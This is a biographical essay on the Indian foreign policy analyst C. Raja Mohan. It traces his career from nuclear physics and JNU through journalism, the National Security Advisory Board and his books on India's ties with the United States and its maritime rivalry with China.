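# C. Raja Mohan: a professional biography

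## From nuclear physics to The Hindu, 1970s to 1997

Chilamkuri Raja Mohan, who signs his work C. Raja Mohan, is an Indian foreign policy analyst, newspaper columnist and professor of international relations. *James Crabtree interviews Raja Mohan* (Crabtree, 2022) calls him "perhaps India's most influential foreign policy writer". He is a distinguished professor at Jindal Global University in Delhi and holds the Korea Foundation Chair on Asian Geopolitics at the city's Council for Strategic and Defence Studies, according to *Chilamkuri Raja Mohan*, a profile at the Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS) in Singapore, an institute he once directed. Over some forty years, India moved from keeping its distance from Washington to working closely with it. Raja Mohan, who began as a physicist among campus Marxists, reported on that change as a journalist and argued for it in print.

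### Non-alignment and the 1974 test

Non-alignment was India's Cold War policy of joining neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from 1947 to 1964, shaped it, and his successors kept the name even after India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. Raja Mohan told Crabtree that Indians of his generation learned to think of their foreign policy as a matter of idealism, leadership of the Third World and resistance to imperialists. He traced this to the English-educated lawyers who dominated politics after independence, liberal internationalists with roots in a socialist and anti-imperialist tradition. He compared them with the founders of Bolshevik Russia, Communist China and the Islamic Republic of Iran, who also took office with a grand idea of how the world ought to work.

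The comparison is loose, since India's leaders came to power through a negotiated British withdrawal and then held elections. But it does explain his verdict that the resulting worldview was "impossible to sustain". Defenders of non-alignment reply that a poor country served its interests rather well by taking aid from both blocs and staying out of their wars.

Support for nuclear disarmament was part of the same outlook. Joshi (2012), in *India's Disarmament Myths and Political Realities*, traces this commitment to Nehru and argues that it became increasingly rhetorical after 1964, when China exploded its first bomb. On 18 May 1974, India exploded its own nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. Indira Gandhi's government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion", of the sort that engineers might one day use for mining or moving earth. Few foreign governments accepted this,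 because the same device could also be used as a weapon.

India had broken no treaty. It had refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967. But the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules, and India's civilian nuclear trade shrank for three decades. India had shown that it could make a bomb but continued to insist that it did not mean to. Much of Raja Mohan's later work concerns the way out of that position.

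### Physics at Andhra, disarmament at JNU

He took his first two degrees, a BSc and an MSc, both first class, at Andhra University on India's east coast. The source for this is RSIS's *Dr C. Raja Mohan*, a staff page at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, where he later taught. The master's was in nuclear physics. (In Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *C. Raja Mohan* the second degree appears as an MA, probably a slip, since an MSc is the usual degree in physics.)

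In 1974, the year of India's Pokhran nuclear test, he entered the international studies programme at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in Delhi, in a department that worked on arms control and disarmament. His MPhil dissertation, "Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy: American and Soviet Experience", appears under 1976 in JNU's *MPhil Degrees Awarded till March 2014* (2014). Both superpowers had experimented with nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and their programmes were the precedent for India's description of its own device as peaceful.

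Raja Mohan received his PhD in 1982, also under T. T. Poulose. Jawaharlal Nehru University's *PhD Degrees Awarded* lists the thesis as "Nuclear Energy and the Developing Nations: A Study of Technological and Political Implications". Poulose's earlier MPhil students had written mostly on disarmament diplomacy, such as the British and Swedish roles in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee or Soviet policy in the 1950s. Raja Mohan twice chose to write about nuclear technology and its politics, as one might expect of a physicist.

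The MPhil list for the years around Raja Mohan's MPhil includes Brahma Chellaney, later a prominent strategic commentator; T. V. Paul, later a professor at McGill University; and S. Jaishankar, who wrote in 1977 on the nuclear factor in post-war diplomacy and became India's foreign minister in 2019.

The main source on how those years affected Raja Mohan's thinking is what he told Crabtree in November 2021, more than four decades later. People tend to remember events that distant as tidier than they were, and his account may do the same.

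Raja Mohan remembered the 1974 nuclear test as his first encounter with real foreign policy. India claimed that the explosion was peaceful, and "everybody in the world thought India was being crazy". He said many Indian decision-makers honestly believed the claim because they had grown up with an ideology of peace and disarmament, though the strategic case for acquiring nuclear weapons was plain. On his account, officials could sincerely believe in disarmament and still do what a state with a nuclear-armed neighbour had reason to do. Some who study the Indian programme instead treat the peaceful language as a cover for weapons work.

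The campus also influenced him. He recalled that Marxism was "rampant" at JNU, in every variety from orthodox communism to Maoism and Trotskyism, and that some students followed the quarrels of British Trotskyists more closely than events in India. A photograph published with the interview shows him in the students' union office in the 1970s. He had broken with the left by the time he was thirty. He was sixty-eight when the interview came out, so the break came no later than about 1983, close to when he received his doctorate. He kept, in his words, the "deep structural analysis that Marxism offers".

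### What he means by realism

Realism is the view that states act mainly on interest and relative power, whatever ideals they profess. It might appeal to a former Marxist because Marxism also explains what a government does by its position rather than its speeches. Raja Mohan names Reinhold Niebuhr, E. H. Carr and Raymond Aron among the writers he learns from. Niebuhr had been a socialist and Carr wrote a long, rather sympathetic history of Soviet Russia, so others had moved from the left to realism before him. He also names the historian Mark Mazower and the *Mahabharata*, the Sanskrit epic of a dynastic war, in which he finds an "ethical realism" about war, peace and statecraft.

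Raja Mohan explained realism to Crabtree by comparing it to physics. He said that Newton's laws of gravity are natural and nobody can argue with them, and that similar laws make each state look to its own interests. In his view, the style of diplomacy varies with a country's tradition and culture. He also holds that India once had a realist tradition, abandoned it, and is now rediscovering it.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If the laws of state behaviour were like Newton's, India could not have neglected them for forty years. The more plausible reading is that a state can act on other principles for a time, to its own detriment, until its circumstances force a correction. That would fit the importance he gives to 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and India, in his phrase, "was broke". But on this reading realism is partly advice, which can be wrong in a way that a law of nature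 cannot. He half conceded this when Crabtree asked whether his books describe a change already under way or argue for one, answering, "I suppose I mix both."

### From the institute to the newspaper

He said his first job was at one of the first defence think tanks in Asia. This was the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA) in New Delhi, which ISAS lists among his former affiliations. *The Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses at 60* (Sinha 2025) links its founding in 1965 to India's defeat by China three years earlier, which exposed a lack of strategic thinking as well as of arms. By IDSA's own account, the defence minister Yeshwantrao Chavan led a delegation to the United States in May 1964 to discuss support for India's defence plan. He and his defence secretary came home impressed by the US Defense Department's quantitative methods and began discussing an Indian counterpart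 to the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that had developed around the US Air Force.

K. Subrahmanyam, a civil servant turned strategist, was the dominant figure at the institute. He was its second director and the father of S. Jaishankar, who appears on the JNU list. *K. Subrahmanyam and the IDSA*, a memorial article, credits him with making the institute autonomous and mentoring several generations of scholars. He was also one of the best-known advocates of an Indian nuclear deterrent. Raja Mohan, a young specialist with a physics degree and a thesis on nuclear energy, was an obvious recruit.

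While at the institute, Raja Mohan got a regular slot in *The Hindu*, the English-language daily published from Madras (now Chennai), as a sideline. He wrote at first on nuclear weapons and arms control, then more widely, on American relations with China and Russia and on India's role in the world. *The Hindu* later asked whether he would like to report from Washington. "I was just an academic," he recalled, and he saw the offer as a big opportunity.

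### Washington

The interview does not mention his fellowship at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a Washington institution funded by Congress. USIP's *Former Fellows and Fellowship Projects* lists him as a Peace Fellow for 1992–93. It still gives his affiliation as research associate at IDSA and does not mention *The Hindu*. His project dealt with security between India and Pakistan and the prospects for force reductions and confidence-building measures, which are modest agreements that make surprise and miscalculation less likely. The two countries had recently concluded two such agreements, one not to attack each other's nuclear installations and one to give notice of large military exercises.

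So he may well have arrived in Washington as a researcher and then become a correspondent there, probably in 1993. The affiliation is not conclusive, since he was already writing for the paper while at IDSA. If the inference is right, he was a resident reporter for only about two years.

He had arrived with the JNU view that the Americans were warmongers and the Russians were underdogs fighting for peace. The collapse of the Soviet Union had already weakened that view ("How come the good guys lost?"), and daily contact with Washington ended it. He had expected an "evil empire" but found a city that was "mostly chaos", with a "deeply disaggregated" policy system in which several schools of thought competed and none was fully in charge.

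This taught him about how American policy gets made, but it did not persuade him that the Americans were right, and he still remembered the Washington of those years as a "triumphal empire". A weaker country can do little except resist a government with a single imperial purpose, but it can look for allies inside a government that is divided over policy. Raja Mohan does not say this explicitly, but his later case for engaging Washington depends on something like it.

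He told Crabtree that the posting did not immediately make him an Atlanticist (an Indian who wants closer ties with both America and Europe) or even "especially pro-American."

### Diplomatic editor, 1995 to 1997

In 1995 he returned to India as diplomatic editor of *The Hindu*. He could now talk to ministers, and he had what he called a "ringside view" as the government worked out how to deal with a single superpower.

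Biographical notes disagree about his titles at the paper. Raja Mohan himself says he was diplomatic editor, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists him as both diplomatic editor and Washington correspondent. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dr C Raja Mohan* (2016) lists him as Washington correspondent and strategic affairs editor. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *C. Raja Mohan* repeats that sentence almost word for word, so the two are hardly independent sources. An earlier ISAS biography also lists him as strategic affairs editor.

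Raja Mohan almost certainly held two titles at *The Hindu*, diplomatic editor from 1995 and strategic affairs editor by 2003. The blurb of his 2003 book *Crossing the Rubicon*, as reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books, describes him as "strategic affairs editor of the Hindu". He moved to *The Indian Express*, a rival daily, in 2004 and was later strategic affairs editor there too, which is where the Lowy Institute's *C Raja Mohan* places the title. The two papers could easily be confused, but the book appeared before he left *The Hindu*.

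Outlook India's *In Isolation Ward Again*, from the early part of this period, supports his statement that he did not come home an Atlanticist. In 1996 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was finishing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, including the kind that India had called peaceful. The article recounts that India's foreign secretary told the conference on 21 March that India did not regard nuclear weapons as essential to its security. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India would not sign, citing national security. Western governments condemned the refusal, but it had support across the parties in India.

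Raja Mohan's writing agreed with that consensus and opposed Washington's position. In *The Hindu* of 12 July 1996, he described the treaty as a way to entrench the hegemony of the nuclear-weapon states and restrict India's nuclear capability. The charge of hegemony would have been familiar at JNU in the 1970s, while the worry about capability is about national interest, which a realist would put first. The treaty opened for signature that September without India, which carried out its next nuclear tests in May 1998.

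## Nuclear tests, government advice and the case for closer ties with Washington, 1998 to 2009

India carried out five more nuclear tests in May 1998, two months after a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office. This time the government did not call the explosions peaceful. In a letter to Bill Clinton that soon leaked, the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, pointed to a nuclear-armed neighbour (China) that had attacked India in 1962 and had since helped another hostile neighbour (Pakistan) develop nuclear weapons. Pakistan held its own tests within weeks, and the United States imposed sanctions on both countries.

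Raja Mohan told Crabtree that the tests angered the Americans but also "opened the door for the first intensive strategic conversation" between Delhi and Washington. He saw Clinton's visit in 2000, the first by an American president in more than twenty years, as an offer to start afresh.

Chari (2000), who had served in the defence ministry and then ran a research institute in Delhi, was much more pessimistic. In *India's Nuclear Doctrine*, he argued that the tests had made India less safe and harmed its relations with China. In his view, Pakistan's bomb cancelled out much of the advantage that India drew from its larger economy and stronger conventional forces, and emboldened Pakistan to send soldiers into the Kargil heights of Kashmir in 1999. Both men can be right, since Raja Mohan was counting what India gained in Washington and Chari what it lost in its own region. Over the next decade,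 Raja Mohan wrote on the assumption that the gain was worth more.

### The National Security Advisory Board

After the tests, the government created a National Security Council of senior ministers under the prime minister, and a National Security Advisory Board (NSAB) of experts from outside government to advise it. Raghavan (2019), in *The Evolution of India's National Security Architecture*, dates the board to December 1998 and the Council to April 1999.

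The board could not make decisions. It advised on questions that the Council referred to it, and its main function was long-term analysis, as the defence minister told parliament in Lok Sabha's *Constitution of National Security Council and Advisory Board* (2004). Its reports went to the national security advisor, who passed them to ministers. The board seldom met the prime minister. An answer to parliament in late 2002, released by the government's Press Information Bureau, mentions two meetings, in June 1999 and October 2002.

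K. Subrahmanyam, the former director of IDSA, was the first convenor. Chari counts 22 members: eight former civil officials, five retired military officers, four academics, three scientists and two journalists. He describes about 19 of them as known enthusiasts for the bomb. Outlook's *A Sandcastle Blueprint* puts the total at 30 and names several retired foreign secretaries and service chiefs. According to Chari, members aired their views in newspapers and on television, and the government encouraged them to write in support of its policy and sent some of them abroad to promote it.

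### The draft nuclear doctrine

The board's best-known product is the draft nuclear doctrine of 17 August 1999, which set out what India's nuclear weapons were for and how India would control them. *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, published by the Arms Control Association, gives the full text. The doctrine centers on "credible minimum nuclear deterrence", meaning a force just large enough to convince an attacker that India would survive a first strike and retaliate with unacceptable damage. Under the draft, India would never use nuclear weapons first. It also would not use them, or threaten to, against a state that had none, unless that state was aligned with a nuclear power.

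The force would consist of a "triad" of aircraft, mobile land-based missiles and weapons at sea, so that no single strike could destroy all of it. Only the prime minister or a designated successor could order its use. The board did not specify the number of warheads and rejected any limit on research, but it kept worldwide nuclear disarmament as a goal of national security.

Chari thought that these aims conflicted. A force that must survive repeated attacks and still retaliate from land, sea and air need not stay small, and strategists' guesses in Delhi then ranged from 60 to 150 weapons. The draft also called for forces that could become usable "in the shortest possible time", which he found hard to square with a promise never to strike first. It did not mention cost. He blamed these problems on how the board had worked. Members of its nuclear sub-group each wrote a paper on one theme,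 the sub-group merged the papers, and the full board accepted the result without much debate. Chari does not name the sub-group's members, so Raja Mohan's seat on the board is not evidence that he wrote any part of the doctrine.

Brajesh Mishra, the national security advisor, released the doctrine a few weeks after the Kargil fighting ended and shortly before a general election. He said that the government had not yet approved it. The US State Department replied that it did not find the document encouraging, according to Sethi's *The Making of India's Nuclear Doctrine*. Raja Mohan interviewed the foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, for *The Hindu* of 29 November 1999 and asked about the doctrine's standing. Singh described the board as a group of non-official experts and the doctrine as "not a policy document of the Government of India". If the usual dates for Raja Mohan's first term on the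 board are right, he was asking about a paper from his own board.

India's official doctrine is a press note that the Cabinet Committee on Security issued on 4 January 2003, not the board's draft. According to Sethi, the note kept the draft's main features and added arrangements for command and control.

The first board also wrote a 131-page National Security Review, which the government did not publish, though Outlook obtained a summary. The review is closer than the draft doctrine to what Raja Mohan was arguing in print. The board held that "the US is the only effective counterweight to China in Asia" and that Washington would welcome a steady opening of the Indian economy. It advised signing the test ban treaty only if other countries treated India as a nuclear-weapon state in practice, including in the transfer of technology. India reached a bargain of roughly that kind, without the treaty,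 six years after the draft doctrine. The review was a collective document, and it shows at least that some retired officials and generals, as well as columnists, supported closer ties with Washington.

### His terms on the board, and Pugwash

Biographical notes such as Imagindia's *C. Raja Mohan* usually give him two terms on the NSAB, 1998–2000 and 2004–06. Press reports confirm the second. The government announced a new board of fifteen on 2 July 2004, and Rediff (2004) named him as a member six days later. He is not on the next board, announced in August 2006 and listed in Oneindia's *Rasgotra to head reconstituted security body* (2006), or in the list in domain-b's *Prime minister reconstitutes National Security Advisory Board* (2008).

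The evidence for the first term is weaker. *Outlook* names ten members of the original board, adds "many others", and does not mention him. The dates are still plausible, because the government cut the board's membership in mid-2000 and he is not among the fifteen names in the Press Information Bureau's *National Security Advisory Board Reconstituted* (2001).

He may have served a third term. Harvard's Mittal South Asia Institute called him a current member in October 2013, when he held a short fellowship at the university. The Imagindia note probably dates from well before 2013, since the latest book it mentions came out in 2006, so it cannot settle the matter. Without an official list from that period, the third term remains unconfirmed.

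He also led the Indian group of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which has brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957 to work on arms control and the abolition of nuclear weapons. South Asian University's *Professor C Raja Mohan* and a note in the Clingendael Spectator give the dates as 1999–2006, in almost the same words. A speaker's biography for MCC Feszt, a Hungarian festival, gives 1995–2005. The later start has slightly better support.

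Leading a disarmament group while advising a government on its deterrent was less odd in India than it may look, because the board's own draft doctrine called for both a nuclear triad and a world free of nuclear weapons. Chari listed that pairing among the doctrine's glaring anomalies.

### Crossing the Rubicon

Raja Mohan set out his general case in *Crossing the Rubicon*, published in India in 2003 and by Palgrave in New York in 2004. The title refers to the river Julius Caesar crossed, after which he could not turn back. As Raja Mohan summarised the book to Crabtree, India had moved away from a state-led socialist economy, reconnected with the West, and replaced non-alignment and anti-imperialism with pragmatic self-interest in its dealings with the world.

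The changes support one another. In 1991 India had nearly run out of foreign exchange, and it had to look largely to the West for investment and export markets. Anti-imperialist language made this awkward. Raja Mohan asked whether India needed a new framework for this world "rather than the one we inherited after independence".

The book's best-known image is of India as a prickly, defensive porcupine that was becoming more like a tiger. The image implies that India would go beyond defending itself and become active in its own region, which better relations with Washington did not by themselves require.

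The book mixes reporting with advocacy, as Raja Mohan admits his books generally do. He watched how officials dealt with new problems and reported on it, but he could also ask the same officials whether they might go further, with the Americans or in a peace process with Pakistan. Many columnists do this, and it isn't improper, but it affects how far readers can rely on the book as a record. The title is also a form of advocacy, since it presents India as having already crossed the river and so implies that the hesitant are too late to object.

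Many of them objected anyway. He said in 2021 that the porcupine mentality was "so ingrained in the Indian psyche" that shedding it was a fight. He had expected people to accept the need for change much sooner, and conceded that "perhaps I did underestimate the resistance".

### Troops for Iraq

The resistance was clear in 2003, the year the book appeared. The United States invaded Iraq in March, and in April India's parliament unanimously passed a resolution deploring the war. In May Washington asked India for an army division of some 17,000 to 20,000 soldiers to help with the occupation. The Wire (2016) reconstructed the two months of argument that followed.

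On 25 May, Raja Mohan urged Vajpayee in *The Hindu* to take the "bold decision" and send the troops. He wrote that the prime minister's standing among world leaders would rise "dramatically". Sending a large force, he argued, would show that India was ready to use military power beyond the subcontinent, while refusing would show that it was not yet prepared to leave "the narrow South Asian political box". He replied to those who wanted a United Nations mandate that India had never sought UN cover when it used force in its own neighbourhood. He also argued that the prospect alone of Indian troops had already won India a say in drafting Security Council Resolution 1483 on the occupation, and that the resolution incorporated three Indian concerns.

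All of this is about India's rank in the world. The passages that The Wire quotes contain little about Iraq itself or what the soldiers would do if Iraqis shot at them.

At Lausanne on 2 June, Vajpayee publicly asked five questions, including how long the troops would stay, who would command them, and whether they would have to use force against a revolt. His deputy, L. K. Advani, favoured sending them, as did parts of the defence establishment. Vajpayee also asked the NSAB for a report on the "merits and demerits", according to Nainar's *The Evolution and Roles of India's National Security Council*. By the usual dates, Raja Mohan was not on the board at the time, so he gave his advice as a journalist rather than in private with the official advisers.

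The cabinet turned the request down on 14 July. *The Hindu*, where Raja Mohan had argued for accepting the request, had broken the news on its front page the day before. The official statement from the Press Information Bureau (2003) contained no explicit refusal. It said India "could consider" a deployment if there were an explicit UN mandate, and in the meantime planned a hospital at Najaf, jointly with Jordan. Yashwant Sinha, then foreign minister, told The Wire that Vajpayee had made up his mind weeks or even months before he informed the Americans. If so, Vajpayee may have decided before Raja Mohan's column appeared.

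Writers on the left attacked the idea of sending Indian troops to Iraq. *Dying for Dubya*, Siddharth Varadarajan's 2003 article in *The Times of India*, opens with the tombstones of Indian labourers and bullock drivers in the British war cemetery at Basra. Praful Bidwai argued in *Indian Troops in Iraq* that the invasion had failed every test of a just war and that a later UN resolution could not remedy this. He blamed "America's apologists in the media and the foreign policy establishment", some of whom believed that Indian and American interests now largely coincided. That description fits Raja Mohan, though Bidwai may not have had him in mind.

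*Courting disaster in Iraq* (2003), published in *The Hindu*'s sister magazine *Frontline*, came closest to answering the column's reasoning, though it did not name him either. It addressed the claim that India had itself bypassed the UN, in Bangladesh in 1971 and in Sri Lanka in 1987. It argued that in 1971 millions of refugees and a brutal war next door gave India a plausible case that its own security was at stake, and that the Sri Lankan operation had been a disaster and was no example to follow.

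Later events supported the critics. The Caravan's *On Gaza, India has chosen to be on the wrong side of history* treats the refusal to send troops as plainly correct, and Sanjaya Baru, an editor who had supported sending them, told The Wire that with hindsight it would have been a bad idea. But Satish Nambiar, a retired general, still believed in 2016 that an Indian force might have drawn in other non-Western countries and helped to restore order.

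Raja Mohan's advice also does badly by the realist's own standard of national interest. India did not send its soldiers, and two years later Washington offered it something far more valuable than a role in the occupation.

### Professor, editor and adviser

Raja Mohan became professor of South Asian studies at JNU, where he had taken his doctorate, and held the post from 2003 to 2005, according to Imagindia. His move to *The Indian Express* as strategic affairs editor is usually dated to 2004. Since Rediff described him in July 2004 as a former journalist now at the university, he probably moved in the second half of that year. He may have held both posts for a time.

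The new Congress government of Manmohan Singh had meanwhile put him on the NSAB. Rediff complained that the board was weak on nuclear matters. Earlier boards had included former heads of the atomic energy and space establishments, but Raja Mohan was the only member of this one known for his work on nuclear strategy. He was its most obvious nuclear specialist when India and the United States began nuclear negotiations. This does not show that he influenced the talks, since the board answered only the questions ministers put to it and its advice was confidential.

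### The civil nuclear agreement and *Impossible Allies*

On 18 July 2005, George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh announced a plan to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India, which rules adopted after its 1974 test had largely shut off. India still refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the plan, it would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to international inspectors, and continue its voluntary halt on nuclear testing. In return, the United States would change its law and persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception. India could then import reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons.

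Raja Mohan's *Impossible Allies: Nuclear India, United States and the Global Order* came out in 2006, while the negotiations were still under way. The author's note in the bookseller Bagchee's listing for the book identifies him to readers as both an editor at *The Indian Express* and a member of the NSAB. He was therefore writing about the agreement for a newspaper and in a book while serving on a board that advised the government negotiating it.

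Mohan told Crabtree that the nuclear issue was "the pivot on which India turned" and that *Impossible Allies* captures the American arguments for improving relations with India. *Crossing the Rubicon* had been mostly about how Indians were changing their minds. *Impossible Allies* adds the American side, since no Indian government could end the embargo unless Washington came to see a nuclear-armed India as useful. If that happened, a dispute that had divided the two countries for thirty years could bring them together. When the book came out in 2006, the plan to end the embargo still faced several votes in Washington, Vienna and Delhi.

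The Indian left parties, whose votes kept Singh in office, opposed the agreement because they thought it would tie India's foreign policy to Washington's. Frontline had made the same charge over Iraq, warning that India would become a minor ally of a power whose dominance was unlikely to last. When Crabtree raised the subject, Raja Mohan compared the India of 1991 with the India of thirty years later and said that "the change is real and dramatic". That is a fair reply to anyone who said the change would not happen, but it does less to address the left's worry about how far India could depend on the Americans and what it would have to give up in return.

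Nuclear hawks objected for the opposite reason. Chari records that after the 1998 tests Bharat Karnad, a strategist in Delhi, called for a force of 1,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs. Karnad later became a leading opponent of the agreement. He argued that if India came to depend on imported fuel, it could not test again without losing that trade, and so could never be sure that its hydrogen bomb worked. Brahma Chellaney, Raja Mohan's contemporary at JNU, was also a persistent critic.

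Raja Mohan did not address the hawks' case with Crabtree, but his account of 1998 suggests an answer to it. If the tests were valuable mainly because they made Washington talk seriously to India, further tests would put that gain at risk. A hawk would reply, also on realist grounds, that a deterrent has to work whatever Washington thinks.

The left withdrew its support in July 2008. Singh narrowly won a confidence vote, the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted the exception in September, and the two governments signed the agreement in October. Raja Mohan has still been hard on that government, telling Crabtree that it was "like a deer caught in the headlights", courted by everyone and held back by the left and by the Congress party's own leaders. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Singh having risked his office for the agreement, unless it is about how little he did with it afterwards.

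Raja Mohan had left Delhi before the vote. He moved to Singapore in 2007 as a professor at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, part of Nanyang Technological University, and stayed until 2009.

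## China, the Indian Ocean and the direction of two institutes, 2009 to 2021

In September 2009 Raja Mohan moved from Singapore to Washington to take up the Kissinger Chair at the Library of Congress. The Library's *Henry Alfred Kissinger Chair and Lecture in Foreign Policy and International Relations* describes the chair as a senior research post, open to scholars of any nationality, with a normal residence of ten months. He stayed for six, until February 2010. In the Library's *Kissinger Chairs Reflect on the 20th Anniversary of the Chair's Establishment* (2021), he recalls going there to work on *Samudra Manthan*, a book about the naval rivalry between India and China. His two earlier books had been mostly about India and the United States.

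After Washington he worked at two research institutes in Delhi, the Centre for Policy Research (CPR) and the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), but the sources disagree on the order. The Carnegie Endowment's *Executive Summary* (2012), a synopsis of the new book, lists him as head of ORF's strategic studies programme in October 2012. A year later the Belfer Center's *Future of Diplomacy Project Selects Senior Indian Strategist*, a notice of his two-week fellowship at Harvard, lists him as a senior fellow at CPR. By January 2016 he was a distinguished fellow at ORF, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Announcing the Launch of Carnegie India* (2016).

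Read literally, these dates mean that he left ORF for CPR and then went back. More likely, Harvard used an old biography, in which case he was at CPR from about 2010 to 2012 and at ORF from 2012 to 2016. The version at the Mittal South Asia Institute, also at Harvard, opens its list of his recent books with one from 2009, although *Samudra Manthan* had been out for a year. The same biography is the source for his unconfirmed third term on the National Security Advisory Board, so that term, if he served it, may also have come before 2013. The Belfer notice counts against this reading because it includes his nonresident post at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which began only in 2012.

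### A change of mind about China

Raja Mohan told Crabtree that at first he was "not anti-China at all". He travelled to China often in the 1990s, and as "some kind of ex-Marxist" he had a feel for Chinese history and politics. He shared the prevailing view in Delhi that India and China could rise together without conflict.

Raja Mohan dates the change to 2008, when, in his account, China's leaders concluded from the global financial crisis that their country had arrived as a major power and no longer had to be nice to India. He was living in Singapore at the time and could watch the Chinese navy emerge, while China was becoming active in Sri Lanka and Myanmar. Events at the time give his date some support, since China sent warships to the Gulf of Aden that December to protect shipping from Somali pirates and has kept a naval presence there since.

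India's main grievances against China were much older, and Vajpayee had set them out in his 1998 letter to Clinton. By 2008, however, China could do more, and could do it farther from home. Raja Mohan says the Chinese are neither good nor bad, but they are strong and India has to be prepared. This is a realist's view, since it does not depend on Chinese ill will. But it raises the question of why he had not worried earlier, given that the Chinese economy had grown by about ten per cent a year through the 1990s.

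### *Samudra Manthan*: from the Himalayas to the sea

The Carnegie Endowment published *Samudra Manthan: Sino-Indian Rivalry in the Indo-Pacific* in October 2012. The title, which means "churning the ocean", comes from a Hindu myth in which gods and demons churn the sea for an elixir of immortality and the god Vishnu tilts the contest in the gods' favour. In Raja Mohan's analogy, China and India churn the ocean and the United States plays Vishnu's role, though without his omnipotence.

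He begins with trade to explain why China and India, rivals on land, should also become rivals at sea. Once they had opened their economies, both depended on imported oil and on goods that travel by ship. This gave them a reason to want navies that could operate far from home, and economic growth gave them the money. The US Navy had long kept the sea routes open, but he and a retired American admiral agreed at the book's launch that neither government could be sure it always would. Carnegie Endowment's *Sino-Indian Maritime Rivalry* (2012) summarises the event.

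A navy that operates far from home needs friendly ports, and many of those useful to China and India were in each other's neighbourhood. China was making port calls around the Indian Ocean and looking for long-term access there. India had said for decades that its interests ran from Aden to Malacca, the two ends of the Indian Ocean, but its ships now went regularly into the Pacific. India was also exploring for oil off Vietnam and advising Singapore's submariners. Raja Mohan pointed out that India had few weapons to sell to its neighbours, so it offered them its sailors' expertise instead.

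The result is what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which each state arms for its own safety and so makes the other feel less safe. Good intentions do not remove the dilemma, because neither state can be certain of the other's, and an unsettled border gave China and India further reason for suspicion. Raja Mohan compared both countries' attitude to nearby waters with the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century American warning to European powers to stay out of the Americas. Two such doctrines in adjoining seas were likely to conflict. Nuclear weapons made the rivalry more serious, because deterrence between the two countries would come to depend partly on submarines, a point that Outlook's *Straightening The Straits* draws from the book. India's draft nuclear doctrine of 1999 had already provided for nuclear weapons at sea.

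The term "Indo-Pacific" treats the Indian and Pacific Oceans as one strategic region. On this view, China's disputes over Taiwan matter to the Indian navy because Chinese ships occupied there cannot be in the Bay of Bengal, and India is part of the balance of power across maritime Asia rather than a minor presence in East Asia. Raja Mohan argued that the idea of a single region was old and that the habit of separating South Asia from East Asia was recent. He drew on Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American theorist of sea power, and K. M. Panikkar, an Indian diplomat and historian who had urged his country to pay attention to the ocean.

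He later described the book as one of the first to delineate the region. That seems fair, although he did not invent the idea. Shinzo Abe, then prime minister of Japan, had spoken to India's parliament in 2007 about the "confluence of the two seas".

The United States is part of the argument because neither China nor India could replace it as the strongest naval power. *Samudra Manthan* (2012) presents the three as locked in a "triangular struggle" despite their very unequal fleets. In *Book Review*, a long assessment, the former Indian ambassador Fabian sets out the three kinds of order that Raja Mohan considered. One was cooperative security, in which all the states of the region work through common institutions. Raja Mohan thought this could deal with "tame" problems such as piracy but probably not with "wicked" ones such as rival claims to territory. Another was a concert, in which the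 strongest powers consult each other and restrain themselves, as Europe's did after Napoleon. This would require America to give up its primacy and China to give up its hopes of regional dominance, and he doubted that either would.

The remaining possibility was a balance of power, in which states build up their own strength or join with others to keep a stronger state from dominating. He expected China and India to pursue all three possibilities at once. Much would depend on Washington, which could not easily rank India above China because a break with China would do far more damage to the American economy. India was the weakest of the three countries and the most hesitant. It had reached out boldly to the United States between 1998 and 2008 and then slowed down. A review of *Samudra Manthan* (2013) published by IDSA, his first employer, highlights his warning of a "tipping point" at which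 Chinese assertiveness would drive India towards the United States.

His recommendations were modest compared with the problem he described. He wanted China and India to agree on rules for encounters between their warships, as the American and Soviet navies had done, to hold regular talks on maritime security, and to open a three-way dialogue with Washington. But he said at the launch that these measures would have limited effect, and that the decisive factor would be whether the United States carried out its promised shift of attention and forces to Asia.

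### How the argument has held up

Bajpaee (2014) gave *Samudra Manthan* its most searching review, in *Contemporary Southeast Asia*. Bajpaee accepted that the rivalry was real and that both countries were turning to the sea, but thought the book was "getting ahead of itself". Bajpaee argued that the army still outranked the navy in both countries, and that growing fleets could also cooperate, as Chinese warships did when they escorted foreign merchant vessels through the Gulf of Aden. Bajpaee also contrasted the western Pacific, where governments quarrelled over islands and boundaries, with the Indian Ocean, where the main threats were pirates, traffickers and terrorists. The review concluded that the roots of the trouble between China and India remained in the Himalayas.

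Stuenkel (2013), in *Book Review*, raised some of the same doubts and added that some readers in the Global South would think Raja Mohan had accepted a Western story that suited American hegemony, because he predicted that the rising powers would compete with each other rather than unite against the United States. Fabian found the book largely persuasive but thought that its triangle should have been a polygon with at least five sides, because Japan and Vietnam had their own reasons to fear China and were not simply reacting to a contest between China and India.

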